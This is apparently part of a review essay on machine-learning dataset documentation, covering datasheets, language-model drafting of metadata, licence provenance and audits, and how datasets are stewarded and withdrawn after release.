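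Some of that work is visible, such as the six to 24 hours people took to complete a template for FactSheets, a format for documenting AI systems. Other work is easy to overlook. For example, a datasheet includes a question about how much the data collectors were paid, and a student on the forum team could answer it only if the university or the crowdwork platform kept those records and shared them. Creators must also make ethical judgements for which most engineers have no training, such as whether a viewpoint would be harmful to include. An earlier study by Heger and colleagues, which the review cites, found that practitioners struggled to see how the questions related to responsible AI and to write for people who did not know their data.

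Most designers of documentation tools tried to make them suit any dataset and left users to adapt them. A narrower tool, such as a datasheet for art collections, can include more relevant questions in familiar terms, but its answers are harder to compare with those for other data. In 30 of the 51 cases, the designers did not mention involving users or other affected people in the design. Designers also tended to hope that an enthusiast inside each organisation would get colleagues to adopt the tool, and seldom explained how it would fit with the databases and software that people already used.

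Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues therefore want institutions to do more of the work. NeurIPS's experience in 2025 supports them. Once hosts produced the core metadata, 82% of the 851 authors who answered the survey described the process as smooth. Most of the 16% who had difficulties ran into technical problems, such as datasets of a terabyte or more and upload limits.

The review is weaker at explaining why people don't document their datasets. It relies on what designers published about their tools, and did not follow any team that considered writing a datasheet and decided against it. Such a team may have seen no reward for writing one. And if reviewers hold stated limitations against authors, even a form that takes no effort to fill in will produce cautious answers.

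### Whether users read the records

People looking for data read some of what dataset creators write. *Less Is More?* (2026) cites several studies in which users relied heavily on a plain-language overview to decide whether a dataset was relevant and worth reusing. But an overview is the first thing on the page, and those findings don't establish that users read as far as any stated limitations.

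The link between cards and downloads has at least three possible explanations. Documentation may attract users, which is how the link is often interpreted. Popularity could as easily lead to documentation, because the creators of a popular dataset get more questions and have more reason to write the answers down. A well-known laboratory might also attract downloads and write good cards without one causing the other.

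Yang and colleagues trained a language model, BERT, to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card. When they deleted the section on how to use the data, predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. They treat this as evidence that the section increases downloads, but they didn't show the shortened cards to users. The model would learn the same association if careful teams both write usage sections and make better datasets.

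Experiments with real users are rare. In 2021 Karen Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they worked on a problem using a dataset she had chosen for its ethical flaws. She gave 11 of them a datasheet. They consulted it and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This is the most direct support for the third premise, but the group was small, and engineers may read more carefully when a researcher is watching than they would before a deadline.

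A dataset host such as Hugging Face could run a much larger test with little effort. It could show a dataset's limitations at the top of its page to a random half of visitors, then compare how many in each half downloaded it.

### Whether users can act on them

A researcher can act on specific facts in a dataset's record, but not on a vague warning about bias. If she learns from the forum dataset's record how often patients disagreed with the mood labels, she can work around the problem, for instance by collecting new labels. If she learns that nobody asked the members for consent, her only real choice is not to use the data.

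Many cards are closer to the last of these. Yang and colleagues had five people give 150 cards scores out of 5. The two lowest averages were 1.14 for guidance on how to use the data and 1.21 for information on how its creators had processed it. The general description averaged 2.92.

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that people who proposed documentation tools generally gave no evidence that the tools achieved their aims, though other researchers later produced some evidence for the most widely adopted tools. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a study in which interactive cards helped people understand how models behave. However, that study concerned models, not datasets, and people who understand a problem may still be unable to fix it.

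Documentation can help users who want to avoid harm, but it does not restrain users who profit from ignoring it. Companies trained commercial image generators on LAION-5B despite the warning in its datasheet, which is evidence against the strongest version of the fourth premise, that a clear warning is enough.

Documentation probably has the most effect when its reader has power over its writer. A conference reviewer can ask for a missing licence and recommend rejection if it isn't supplied. In the 2025 survey, 69% of reviewers found the automated metadata reports useful, and 70% thought the accompanying checklist helped them assess submissions more efficiently. 58% of authors agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, while 15% saw little effect. These are opinions, and NeurIPS did not compare decisions on similar papers with and without the reports. Still,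 reviewers are the only readers for whom there is evidence of both use and influence.

### Records written by machines

According to figures that Arda and colleagues cite, people created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025. Few of the creators will spend a day documenting them, so researchers have tried to use language models instead.

Arda and colleagues gave models the text of a dataset paper and asked them to fill in all 30 Croissant fields, leaving a field empty if the paper did not cover it. Fixed rules scored the ten core fields, and a second language model judged the 20 RAI fields. The judge agreed with the human consensus on 71.5% of 200 cells chosen to include difficult cases. The best system was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the whole paper and answering everything in one go. It scored 0.709 out of 1 overall, with 0.752 on the core fields and 0.687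 on the RAI fields.

Splitting the job into steps, or among several agents, made the results worse with each of the three models tested this way. With Sonnet 4.6, the four split designs scored between 0.566 and 0.652. They left blank 10.9% to 14.8% of the RAI fields that the paper did document, compared with 2.4% for the single pass. Some agents found the right information but put it under another heading.

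When annotators found fault with a model's draft, the answer was incomplete in 43% of cases, belonged in another field in 19.5%, and was made up in only 9.7%. Newer models will probably do better on all three, but they can't extract information that a paper leaves out. In the 102 papers that people checked, 35.6% of the RAI fields had no answer in the text.

Gebru and colleagues' objection to automation applies here, because a model that drafts documentation from the finished paper cannot make a team think before collecting data. An experiment that Arda and colleagues ran for another purpose suggests that authors may not think much when they check the draft, either.

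Their annotators had corrected drafts by an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test whether those drafts had influenced the final answers, the researchers repeated the exercise on ten papers with drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Measured against the new answers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The annotators had largely kept the drafts they were given. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a long answer can be worded correctly in many ways, and dataset creators know things about their data that outside annotators don't. Still, an author working to a deadline will probably also keep most of a fluent draft.

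When a paper contains nothing on some topic, the system that Zhang and colleagues built composes an answer from the cards of similar datasets. It is allowed to borrow limitations, intended uses and ethical considerations, but not facts such as contact details. Even if no one on the team had thought about privacy, the system could give the forum dataset a sensible paragraph about it, and a user would assume that the team had considered the issue.

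Two language models, acting as judges, rated the system's data cards above cards that student annotators had completed, but two groups of human raters preferred the students' cards, by 3.59 to 3.34 in one group and 3.70 to 2.74 in the other. This is a good argument for the NeurIPS rule that reviewers must judge the RAI answers without a language model.

People can write machine-readable records themselves. The online editor that NeurIPS provides for the 2026 fields includes questions about which tasks a dataset was not designed for and under what conditions the authors expect it to fail. Datasheets contain the same kinds of questions, and a person has to answer them. Nobody has yet tested whether authors who use the editor think harder than those who write free prose.

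For a new dataset, a model would be most useful for finding gaps in the documentation. It could read the team's plan or draft paper and list the fields it could not fill. The best system missed only 2.4% of the RAI answers that were present, so a blank field would usually mean that the team had not addressed the question. The team could then address it itself, ideally before collecting any data. Someone would still have to check the list, so checking would replace some of the work that automation saved.

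When an old dataset's creators have moved on, using a model to document it doesn't take away their chance to reflect on the dataset. A record that the model assembles from the paper is better than an empty dataset card, provided that the host labels it as machine-written and leaves the gaps visible.

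## Provenance and licences: where data came from and what may be done with it

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people or software did to it. PROV, the web standard behind Croissant's provenance fields, describes it in terms of entities, activities and agents, as Lu, Qian and Jin explain in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026). In the forum dataset, the posts and labels are entities, scraping and labelling are activities, and the 40 crowdworkers and the student who ran the scraper are agents. A full record would let a reader trace any label to its post and then to the forum.

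A dataset can be documented in detail without a clear record of its provenance. The forum team's card might give the length of the posts, the share of each mood and the rate at which patients disagreed with the labels, yet identify the source only as "an online forum". A user could train a sensible model with that information but could not check whether the forum allowed copying.

A licence is permission from someone entitled to give it. Copyright arises automatically when a person writes something, and its owner can license others to copy or adapt the work. Knowing where a text came from does not give anyone permission to use it. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that several companies used to train language models, came from the pirate library Bibliotik. Jewitt, Li and colleagues report in *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) that the collection circulated under the MIT licence, although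 the books' rights holders had not given permission.

### What the forum team can license

The forum team's open licence on its download can cover only what the team owns. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, explain that copyright in web posts normally belongs to the users who wrote them, as on Reddit, or to the platform, as with Amazon reviews. The team may have limited rights in its labels and in how it selected and arranged the posts. A single label such as "sad" is too short for copyright, though US law can protect a dataset as a compilation and EU law gives database makers a separate right.

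SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, is built the same way. Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia articles. SQuAD's makers could set terms for the questions, but Wikipedia's terms still applied to the passages. According to Mahari and colleagues, most developers seem to assume that they alone own their datasets.

A more accurate notice for the forum dataset would offer the labels under an open licence and state that the posts belong to their authors, who have given no permission. Some licences already make this distinction. ODC-By covers a collection as a whole but not the documents inside it, as *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) points out. Someone who wants to republish a page from a web crawl licensed under ODC-By still needs another basis for doing so.

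Contracts can restrict data too, as Chen, Yoshida and Takada note in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023). If the student registered on the forum and its terms forbid scraping, she may have broken a contract even if copyright law allows the copying. Someone who later downloads the dataset never accepted those terms. Similarly, OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use text generated with its models to develop competing models. Mahari and colleagues found annotations from OpenAI's models in about 12% of the datasets they audited. They consider it unclear how far the terms bind people who only downloaded such a dataset.

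### Software licences on data

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell software, provided that every copy or substantial portion carries the copyright notice and the licence text. It is usually clear what counts as a copy of a program, but less clear with a model trained on 200,000 posts, which contains no file of the posts but may have memorised some of them. Apache and Creative Commons licences set conditions for "derivative" or "adapted" works, and Mahari and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a trained model is one.

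Some licences, such as Creative Commons CC BY, require users to credit the creator, which becomes awkward when a model is trained on hundreds of datasets. Developers often cite only the collection in which they found the datasets, which may not credit the creator of each one.

Non-commercial terms, such as those of CC BY-NC, depend on the purpose of a use, not on who the user is. A university could breach them by selling a service that uses the data, and a company could comply with them in some of its research. The terms are harder to apply when a student trains a model on non-commercial data and releases the model to a start-up that sells access to it. Whether the start-up needs permission from the dataset's owner depends on the model's legal status, which is unsettled.

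Share-alike terms require anyone who publishes an adaptation to use the same licence. If two datasets have different share-alike licences, a team that merges them may be unable to satisfy both.

Researchers disagree about how developers may use datasets with no licence. Jewitt and colleagues apply the ordinary copyright rule, under which the owner keeps all rights. Mahari and colleagues argue that a creator who attached no licence has imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as open to commercial use, depending on the country and how much risk they accept. The stricter reading is better because the lack of a licence does not give permission, and a developer who uses unlicensed data is relying on an exception to copyright.

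### How permissions get lost

Suppose another team merges the forum dataset with a set of patients' letters that a hospital released for non-commercial use only. A developer trains a model on the merged data, and the insurer builds the model into its application.

| Stage | Licence that a user sees | What the user cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Forum dataset | MIT | The team owns the labels but not the posts |
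| Derived dataset | MIT | The letters are for non-commercial use only |
| Model | Apache-2.0 | Which datasets the developer used |
| Application | The insurer's own terms | Which model is inside |

Nobody in this chain has to lie. Each team reads the previous team's label and writes a new one, so the insurer's lawyers can confirm that the model has a permissive licence, meaning one with few conditions, without learning about the letters or the forum.

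Researchers use the term "licence laundering" for the loss or replacement of terms along such a chain. One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 applications on GitHub use. It is labelled Apache-2.0, but Jewitt and colleagues found that nine of its 21 declared training datasets had no declared licence and three had share-alike terms.

### The 2023 licence audit

The Data Provenance Initiative first studied licences and later websites' crawling permissions. Mahari and colleagues audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adapt a trained model to follow instructions. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. They then compared it with the licence labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

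The three platforms gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. By reading papers and repositories, the annotators cut this to 31%, so in most cases a licence existed but had not reached the platform. The labels that were present could also mislead:

| Platform | Datasets labelled for commercial use | Auditors agreed | Auditors found no licence | Auditors found a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
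| GitHub | 519 | 349 (67%) | 112 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 (38%) | 164 | 122 |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 (89%) | 31 | 7 |

Many errors arose because contributors mistook a licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), reports error rates above 50%. That is true of Hugging Face, where 54% of the licences shown were in the wrong category, but on Papers with Code only 14% were. Some of the restrictions are debatable, because the auditors counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence.

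Missing licences remain common in some fields. *Characterizing Datasets for LLM-based Requirements Engineering* (2025), which covers datasets for working out what a piece of software should do, found no explicit licence for 57.4% of them, including 15 of the 21 published in 2025. By contrast, Wu and colleagues could not find a licence for about a seventh of papers in the NeurIPS track.

### Permissive labels without the paperwork

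In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) accepted permissive licence labels as given and checked whether the files those licences require were included.

The researchers began with all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", along with the older models they were derived from. They linked models to datasets using a metadata field where developers can list their training data. They then searched GitHub for Python files containing each model's full name, and analysed the structure of the code to confirm that it loaded the model rather than just mentioning it. After removing projects with no stars and chains with a missing link, they had 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. The chains contained 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

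In 28,724 of the chains, the dataset, model and application each had a permissive label (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). For this subset, the researchers used ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, to look for the full licence text (a match of at least 90%) and a notice identifying the copyright holder.

| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the permissive subset | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
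| Full licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets. Different habits on the two platforms probably explain much of the contrast. Programmers on GitHub usually add a file called LICENSE, while uploaders on Hugging Face choose a licence tag for the dataset card and often add nothing more. Well-known organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organisations, only seven had both the licence text and the notice.

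Jewitt and colleagues next took the few datasets that had both, and checked whether models trained on them repeated the copyright notice. In 16 of 58 cases (27.59%) they did. These models came from all the chains, whatever their own licences. With only 58 cases, involving at most 23 datasets, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%. The loss at the next step is better established. Of 2,104 links to applications from models with complete paperwork, 121 (5.75%) preserved the model's notice.

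Developers declared training datasets for only 136,890 of the 1.9 million models, or 7.1%. These developers may be more careful about licences than the rest, or more willing to reuse public data, so the audit's rates may not hold for the other 93%.

In July 2026 members of the same group published the wider study that includes the MiniLM example. It covers every type of licence and 232,270 chains, of which 62.3% include at least one item with no declared licence. Share-alike terms on a dataset were kept through to the application in 4.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive terms. The second figure is weak evidence that programmers take care over licences, because most choose a permissive one whatever data their application depends on. The study also counts the label "other" as no licence, so items it treats as unlicensed may have terms. For example, it lists ImageNet as unlicensed,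 although ImageNet's makers limit access to non-commercial research and education.

Unlike the other two studies, *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) measures what happens when one model derives from another. It flagged licence mismatches for 50.6% of 908,449 related models.

### What the gaps mean in law

Jewitt and colleagues infer that if the licence text and notices are missing, reuse may fall outside the licence. The default rule would then apply, and only the owner could copy the work. They add that they are not lawyers and do not decide whether a particular dataset licence binds a particular model.

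The inference is probably too strong for a dataset whose real owner chose the MIT label. A court could treat the label itself as evidence of permission, and the duty to include the notice falls on people who pass copies on. The 96.5% is better read as a measure of missing paperwork, which makes permission harder to prove. Complete paperwork would not have helped with Books3, because someone with no rights in the books cannot license them under MIT terms.

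Courts have been fairly clear about redistribution. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright law, and in 2024 a Paris appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching another such licence. Someone who republishes an MIT-licensed dataset without its notice therefore takes a real legal risk. The position of the GitHub applications is less certain, because many include no model files, only a line of code that fetches a model from Hugging Face when the program runs. These projects do not distribute the model, so they may not have to include its licence notice. The audit looks for loading code, so it does not distinguish them from projects that include the model's files.

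Training is more contested. US developers often rely on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission and that judges apply case by case. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), the court rejected the defence where the AI product arguably competed with the source of its training material. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), another court accepted it on the evidence before it. Provenance can decide a case even when the training is lawful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

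Mahari and colleagues argue that fair use is less likely to cover material created purely for training models. A US developer may therefore have a better fair-use argument for the posts in the forum dataset, which members wrote for other patients, than for the labels, which the team commissioned for machine learning. If so, the team's licence matters most for the labels, which are the part of the dataset it can license.

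### Tracing by machine

Tracing a dataset's sources and licence terms by hand is slow. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) at LG AI Research built an AI agent to do it. The agent starts from a dataset's web page and searches for its licence terms and everything its creators used to make it, including other datasets, websites, software and AI models. It then repeats the search for each of these until it finds nothing further.

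The agent scores every item from 1 (riskiest) to 5 on criteria such as the right to modify the data and the presence of personal information. To score the whole dataset, it takes the lowest score on each criterion anywhere in the chain, multiplies it by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. A dataset that scores 5 for the right to modify therefore drops to 1 on that criterion if a single source forbids modification.

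Kim and colleagues tested the agent against lawyers on 216 popular datasets, using an answer key that five legal experts had agreed on. They scored the search for sources by dividing the number of sources in both the answer and the key by the number in either. The agent scored 81% and the lawyers 64%. For finding licence terms, the agent scored 96% and the lawyers 88%. The agent took 53 seconds and cost $0.29 per dataset, while a lawyer took 40 minutes and cost $207.

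The team then ran the agent on 3,612 datasets and all their sources, 17,429 items in total. By their own licences, 2,852 datasets were open to commercial use, but only 605 (21%) still were after the agent traced their sources. This result depends heavily on the scoring rule, because one vague source such as "web data" can put a whole dataset in the worst class. The rule also favours datasets whose creators name no sources, since nothing upstream can lower their score. The agent found no sources for 42% of the datasets it started with.

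Errors also accumulate. If the agent found 81% of the sources at each step, it would find about 53% of those three steps back. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, which describes the public database of results, says that lawyers check the findings but that the company cannot guarantee their accuracy.

Other tools detect conflicts between licences. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, encoded almost 200 licence clauses as rules and report that their prototype can resolve 86.4% of conflicts in applications. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, used language-model agents to read licence terms and found at least one conflict in 52% of the supply chains they studied. Their broad definition of a conflict includes missing licences and differences between MIT and Apache-2.0, which developers routinely combine. They reported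 60 conflicts to the projects concerned, and by the time of writing developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight. Asking a dataset's creators can also be slow, since 40% of the licence questions about datasets on Hugging Face were still unresolved after two years.

Tools cannot recover information that nobody recorded. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) automatically generated 97,940 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. Every required structural field was complete, but information such as a model's limitations was often missing because the model's page did not include it. Kim and colleagues found licence terms for only 8,072 of their 17,429 items, and a manual check showed that most of the missing terms were not on the web.

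Software also cannot tell from a licence file whether the uploader had the right to grant the licence. The makers of the Common Pile, who set out to collect only public-domain and openly licensed text, warn that some wrongly licensed material may have been included and that owners may have changed their terms since late 2024. An agent tracing the forum dataset would have to stop at the words "an online forum", but a member of the team could quickly name the forum if anyone can still reach one.

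## Stewardship: who looks after a dataset after release

Five years after the forum dataset's release, the student who wrote the scraper works for a bank, the supervisor has retired, and emails to the address on the dataset card bounce, but the host still offers the files. A forum member who wants her post removed, or a user who finds a fault in the labels, has nobody to contact.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines what happens to datasets after release, including two that their creators had tried to withdraw.

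### Three face datasets after release

Peng and colleagues listed 54 datasets for recognising faces or people and chose three. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), from 2007, was the most cited. The other two, DukeMTMC (the video of students at Duke University) and MS-Celeb-1M (Microsoft's collection of faces), were the most cited of the datasets that their creators had withdrawn. Both disappeared from their official sites in April 2019.

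The researchers first looked for derived datasets and for models that other people had trained on the faces. They then used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to collect papers that cited the original datasets or any derivative with at least 100 citations. They found 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 7,732 for LFW. They took a fifth of each set, up to 400 papers, and one researcher reviewed all 946 and recorded which dataset, if any, each paper had used.

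Researchers continued to use the withdrawn data. Papers in the sample that appeared in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. These counts scale up to about 365 and 270 uses that year. Some of these projects probably began before April 2019, so the figures do not measure how many researchers knowingly ignored a withdrawal. They also leave out companies that trained on the faces and published nothing.

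Only one of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC involved the original dataset. Sixty-three involved DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images for testing whether software can recognise the same person on different cameras. Its makers seem to have produced it automatically from the original's annotations, and it stayed online when the original was taken down. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 uses involved the original, 17 a derived dataset and 26 a pre-trained model. Deleting the images does not affect people who download such a model, because they never handle the images.

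The three datasets had at least 41 derivatives between them, and 21 of these made a new application possible. One, for example, adds masks to the faces in LFW so that software can learn to recognise people wearing them. Seven added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". LFW's creators could not have refused any of this, because they had released it without a licence.

The withdrawals were also unclear. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper, but the dataset's website just stopped working. Neither team asked people to stop using the data. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts asking where to get the two datasets, and two of the posts mentioned the privacy investigations.

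LFW's creators never withdrew it, but its risks changed. In its early years, software performed so badly on LFW that nobody could have sold a product based on its score. Companies later advertised their scores, and in 2019 the creators added a notice that LFW should not be used to conclude that a system is suitable for any commercial purpose. Even a careful ethics review in 2007 might not have foreseen the need for it. This is the best argument in the study for looking after a dataset throughout its life, and it holds even if nobody behaved badly.

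Peng and colleagues propose dividing stewardship among dataset creators, conferences, users and other researchers. They separate responsibility from blame, since people who did nothing wrong may still be well placed to prevent harm. Creators should write specific licences that cover trained models, keep watching for misuse and require permission for unusual derivatives. Conferences should make authors name their datasets and check whether any have been withdrawn. Users should do more than obey the licence, and other researchers should study old datasets without waiting for a scandal. They assume goodwill and do not address malicious users. Some dataset creators told them that their work already gets too little credit, and that a duty of stewardship would make it even less attractive.

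### How to withdraw a dataset

The creators of Tiny Images handled its withdrawal better. The dataset held about 80 million pictures, which a team at MIT had gathered automatically using words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. In 2020 Prabhu and Birhane showed that its labels included slurs. The creators took it offline and published a letter explaining that the pictures were too small for anyone to find and remove the offensive ones. They asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Hundreds of papers had used it by then, according to Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets drawn from it, stayed in use.

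Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, compared this case with five others and found that only the Tiny Images team had told people not to use the data. They propose that creators publish a six-part report, and illustrate it with FaceFeels, an invented dataset of six million scraped faces for training software to detect emotions. In the example, the dataset's makers kept the email address of everyone who applied for it.

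1. **Reasons.** The creators explain publicly why they are withdrawing the data and whom it could harm.
2. **Execution and mitigation.** They state how they will close access, whom they will tell and which derived datasets should go too. The FaceFeels team emails every applicant and asks another repository to delete its copy and post a notice.
3. **Appeal.** A named contact hears objections. The team accepts appeals for 30 days and answers each within 15.
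4. **Timeline.** Users get time to adjust, unless the danger is urgent. FaceFeels goes offline 30 days after the announcement.
5. **Access after withdrawal.** The team keeps one copy for researchers who audit systems trained on the data, and refuses anyone who wants to train a new one.
6. **Publication check.** Conferences require authors to confirm that they have not used withdrawn data, or that they had permission.

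Luccioni and colleagues also propose giving each dataset a DOI, a permanent identifier that still leads to a page after the data is gone. Only about 3% of computer-vision datasets had one, according to research they cite. They want a large conference or professional body to keep a central list of withdrawn datasets, where anyone could also report a fault. NeurIPS has adopted part of this. Its code of ethics rules out using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except for audits and criticism, and refers authors to a list of known cases.

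The framework depends on preparations that creators must make before release. The FaceFeels team can email its users because it recorded their addresses, but the forum team used an open host and so has no such record. The framework also assumes that the creators are still around. For test datasets whose creators are not, *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) would let government agencies, industry bodies or public-interest groups declare a dataset obsolete. Since these groups may have their own motives, it asks them for extra transparency.

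Advice conflicts on whether a repository should explain why it removed a dataset. *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife* (Curty, 2025) reports that two publishing-ethics organisations, FORCE11 and COPE, recommend leaving a "tombstone" page without the reasons when data is removed over legal problems or risks to people. Omitting the reasons can protect the people in the data, because a detailed explanation may help someone find them. But a researcher who already has a copy won't learn from such a page what to do with it. A short notice such as "withdrawn for privacy reasons, please delete your copies" would avoid most of the risk and still tell her.

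### Withdrawals since 2025

Kaggle followed few of these steps when it removed a collection of facial images in 2026. Researchers had used the collection to train software to detect strokes. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), it included photos of people with Bell's palsy, a different condition, and of politicians and film stars. Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician in Australia, told Kaggle that the dataset was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle did not remove it. He then matched four of the photos to a paper in a Canadian dental journal. Kaggle removed the dataset after the journal complained about copyright.

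The dataset's Kaggle page now shows an error message and no explanation. Kaggle says it tells the uploader why it has acted and how to appeal, but it did not answer a question about how users find out. In June, one journal retracted a paper based on the images, but at least two other papers using them have appeared this year. A second stroke dataset that Barnett had criticised is still online. A July preprint defended using it on the grounds that more than 100 articles had done so, a figure taken from Barnett's critique.

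Publishers have carried out the sixth step, the publication check, after papers were already published. In 2019 a retired engineer uploaded photos of children to Kaggle, many from websites about autism, and research teams trained models to tell autistic children from others. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports that Springer Nature planned to retract 38 papers. Because the data were sensitive, it removed the papers entirely, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*. The engineering body IEEE attached warnings to 25 articles, but several papers from other publishers remain available without a retraction. A check before publication would have spared each publisher a separate investigation only if someone had already listed the dataset as unsafe.

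Common Crawl, the web archive from which LAION-5B and C4 were derived, says it cannot simply edit its archive files after publication, which makes it hard to withdraw pages. In July 2023, The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove the newspaper's articles. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that The Atlantic found many of them still in the archive in 2025, although a Times spokesperson understood that most had been removed. Common Crawl denies misleading publishers and says it has made the requested changes as far as is technically possible. According to Press Gazette, lawyers for a group of publishers are examining whether Common Crawl's statements were misleading.

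One of Common Crawl's responses is worth imitating. In September 2025 it published a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received, because many downstream users did not know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). Developers with an old copy of the data can now look up which publishers object, though they are not obliged to.

Publishers still withdraw some datasets with little public explanation. After an investigation into music datasets, the publisher of Sleeping-DISCO-9M, which covered about 9.7 million commercial tracks, took down its download link and quietly withdrew the accompanying paper. People can still search the dataset through a public tool, according to Interspace Music's *AI Music Dataset Withdrawn as Copyright Lawsuits Against Suno, Udio Advance*. By contrast, a librarian at Hugging Face gave his reasons when he withdrew a dataset of a million posts from the social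 network Bluesky. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reports that he removed the posts the day after uploading them in November 2024 and explained in two sentences that he had violated principles of transparency and consent.

### The powers of a steward

A data steward is a person or body with the power to do five things after a dataset's release:

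- grant access to it,
- correct it,
- notify the people who use it,
- refuse particular uses, and
- withdraw it.

Someone who can do none of these is only a contact person. A steward of the forum dataset would use the first four powers, in order, to decide who may download the posts, delete a member's post, tell earlier users about the deletion, and turn away the insurer. The steward would use the fifth if the whole project proved to be a mistake.

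Four kinds of steward are common or have been proposed. The table gives the typical case, and individual bodies differ.

| | Original creators | Repositories that review datasets | Professional stewards | Bodies run by or for contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant access | Yes, until they release the data openly | Some can restrict downloads | Yes, usually after a written application | Yes, if they hold the only copies |
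| Correct | Yes, while they remain interested | Usually with the depositor's help | Yes, under the institution's rules | Yes, with first-hand knowledge |
| Notify users | Only if they kept a list | Through notices, or by email if users registered | Yes, from the list of approved users | Yes, if users signed agreements |
| Refuse uses | Through a licence | Seldom case by case | Yes | Yes, often their main purpose |
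| Withdraw | From their own site | From the repository, leaving a notice | Yes, and can demand deletion by contract | Yes, and can demand deletion by contract |
| Money | A research grant that ends | Universities, members or fees | An institution, long-term grants or access fees | Donations, grants or licence fees |
| Answer to | Employer, funder and peers | Depositors and funders | Institution, funder and sometimes participants | The people who supplied the data |

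A dataset's creators know it best, so it makes sense to leave corrections to them while they are available. But they also have an interest in its success, since every paper that uses it may cite them, and withdrawing it means giving up some of that credit.

Repositories can outlast any research team. Longjohn and colleagues suggest that repositories issue a new version number whenever a file changes, record a responsible contact for each dataset, and keep a page with the original metadata and the reasons for any withdrawal. Repositories are less consistent in practice. Curty searched several scholarly repositories for retracted datasets and found 13 records that contained actual data. Twelve had "retracted" in the title, but the retraction notes ranged from one sentence to a full explanation. Only OpenICPSR had blocked further downloads. For the five records with usable dates, the retraction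 came between 0 and 1,871 days (just over five years) after publication.

Thirteen records are too few to estimate how common these practices are, and most predate the FORCE11 and COPE guidance. Leaving the data available with a clear label was defensible because its faults were scientific, and other scientists may need to examine what went wrong. The same policy would be wrong for photographs of people who never agreed to appear. Curty also points out that a repository's curators can organise and describe data but cannot usually tell whether someone invented it. Detecting invented data takes a specialist such as Barnett, and he needs a way to get his questions answered.

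**Professional stewards** look after data as part of their job. One example is UK Biobank, which holds health records and genetic data from half a million volunteers. Researchers apply to use the data and pay a fee. UK Biobank knows which researchers it has approved, so when a volunteer withdraws, it tells them to exclude her data.

Universities also act as stewards, on a smaller scale. The University of Oxford hosts an archive of 2,003 family stories from the Second World War, which members of the public contributed between 2022 and 2024. The platform required keywords for every record, and the team worried that standard keywords would misrepresent what contributors had written. In *Letting the Data Speak*, Arana-Catania, Conisbee and Kidd (2026) tested whether AI could draw keywords from the contributors' own words. The AI helped, but a person still had to review the results. The same team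 had gathered the stories, published them and then tried to improve the index, so it had encountered many of the contributors' concerns directly. It depended on one grant for the collection and further university funding for the keywords. Professional stewards need funding for their time as well as a sense of duty to contributors.

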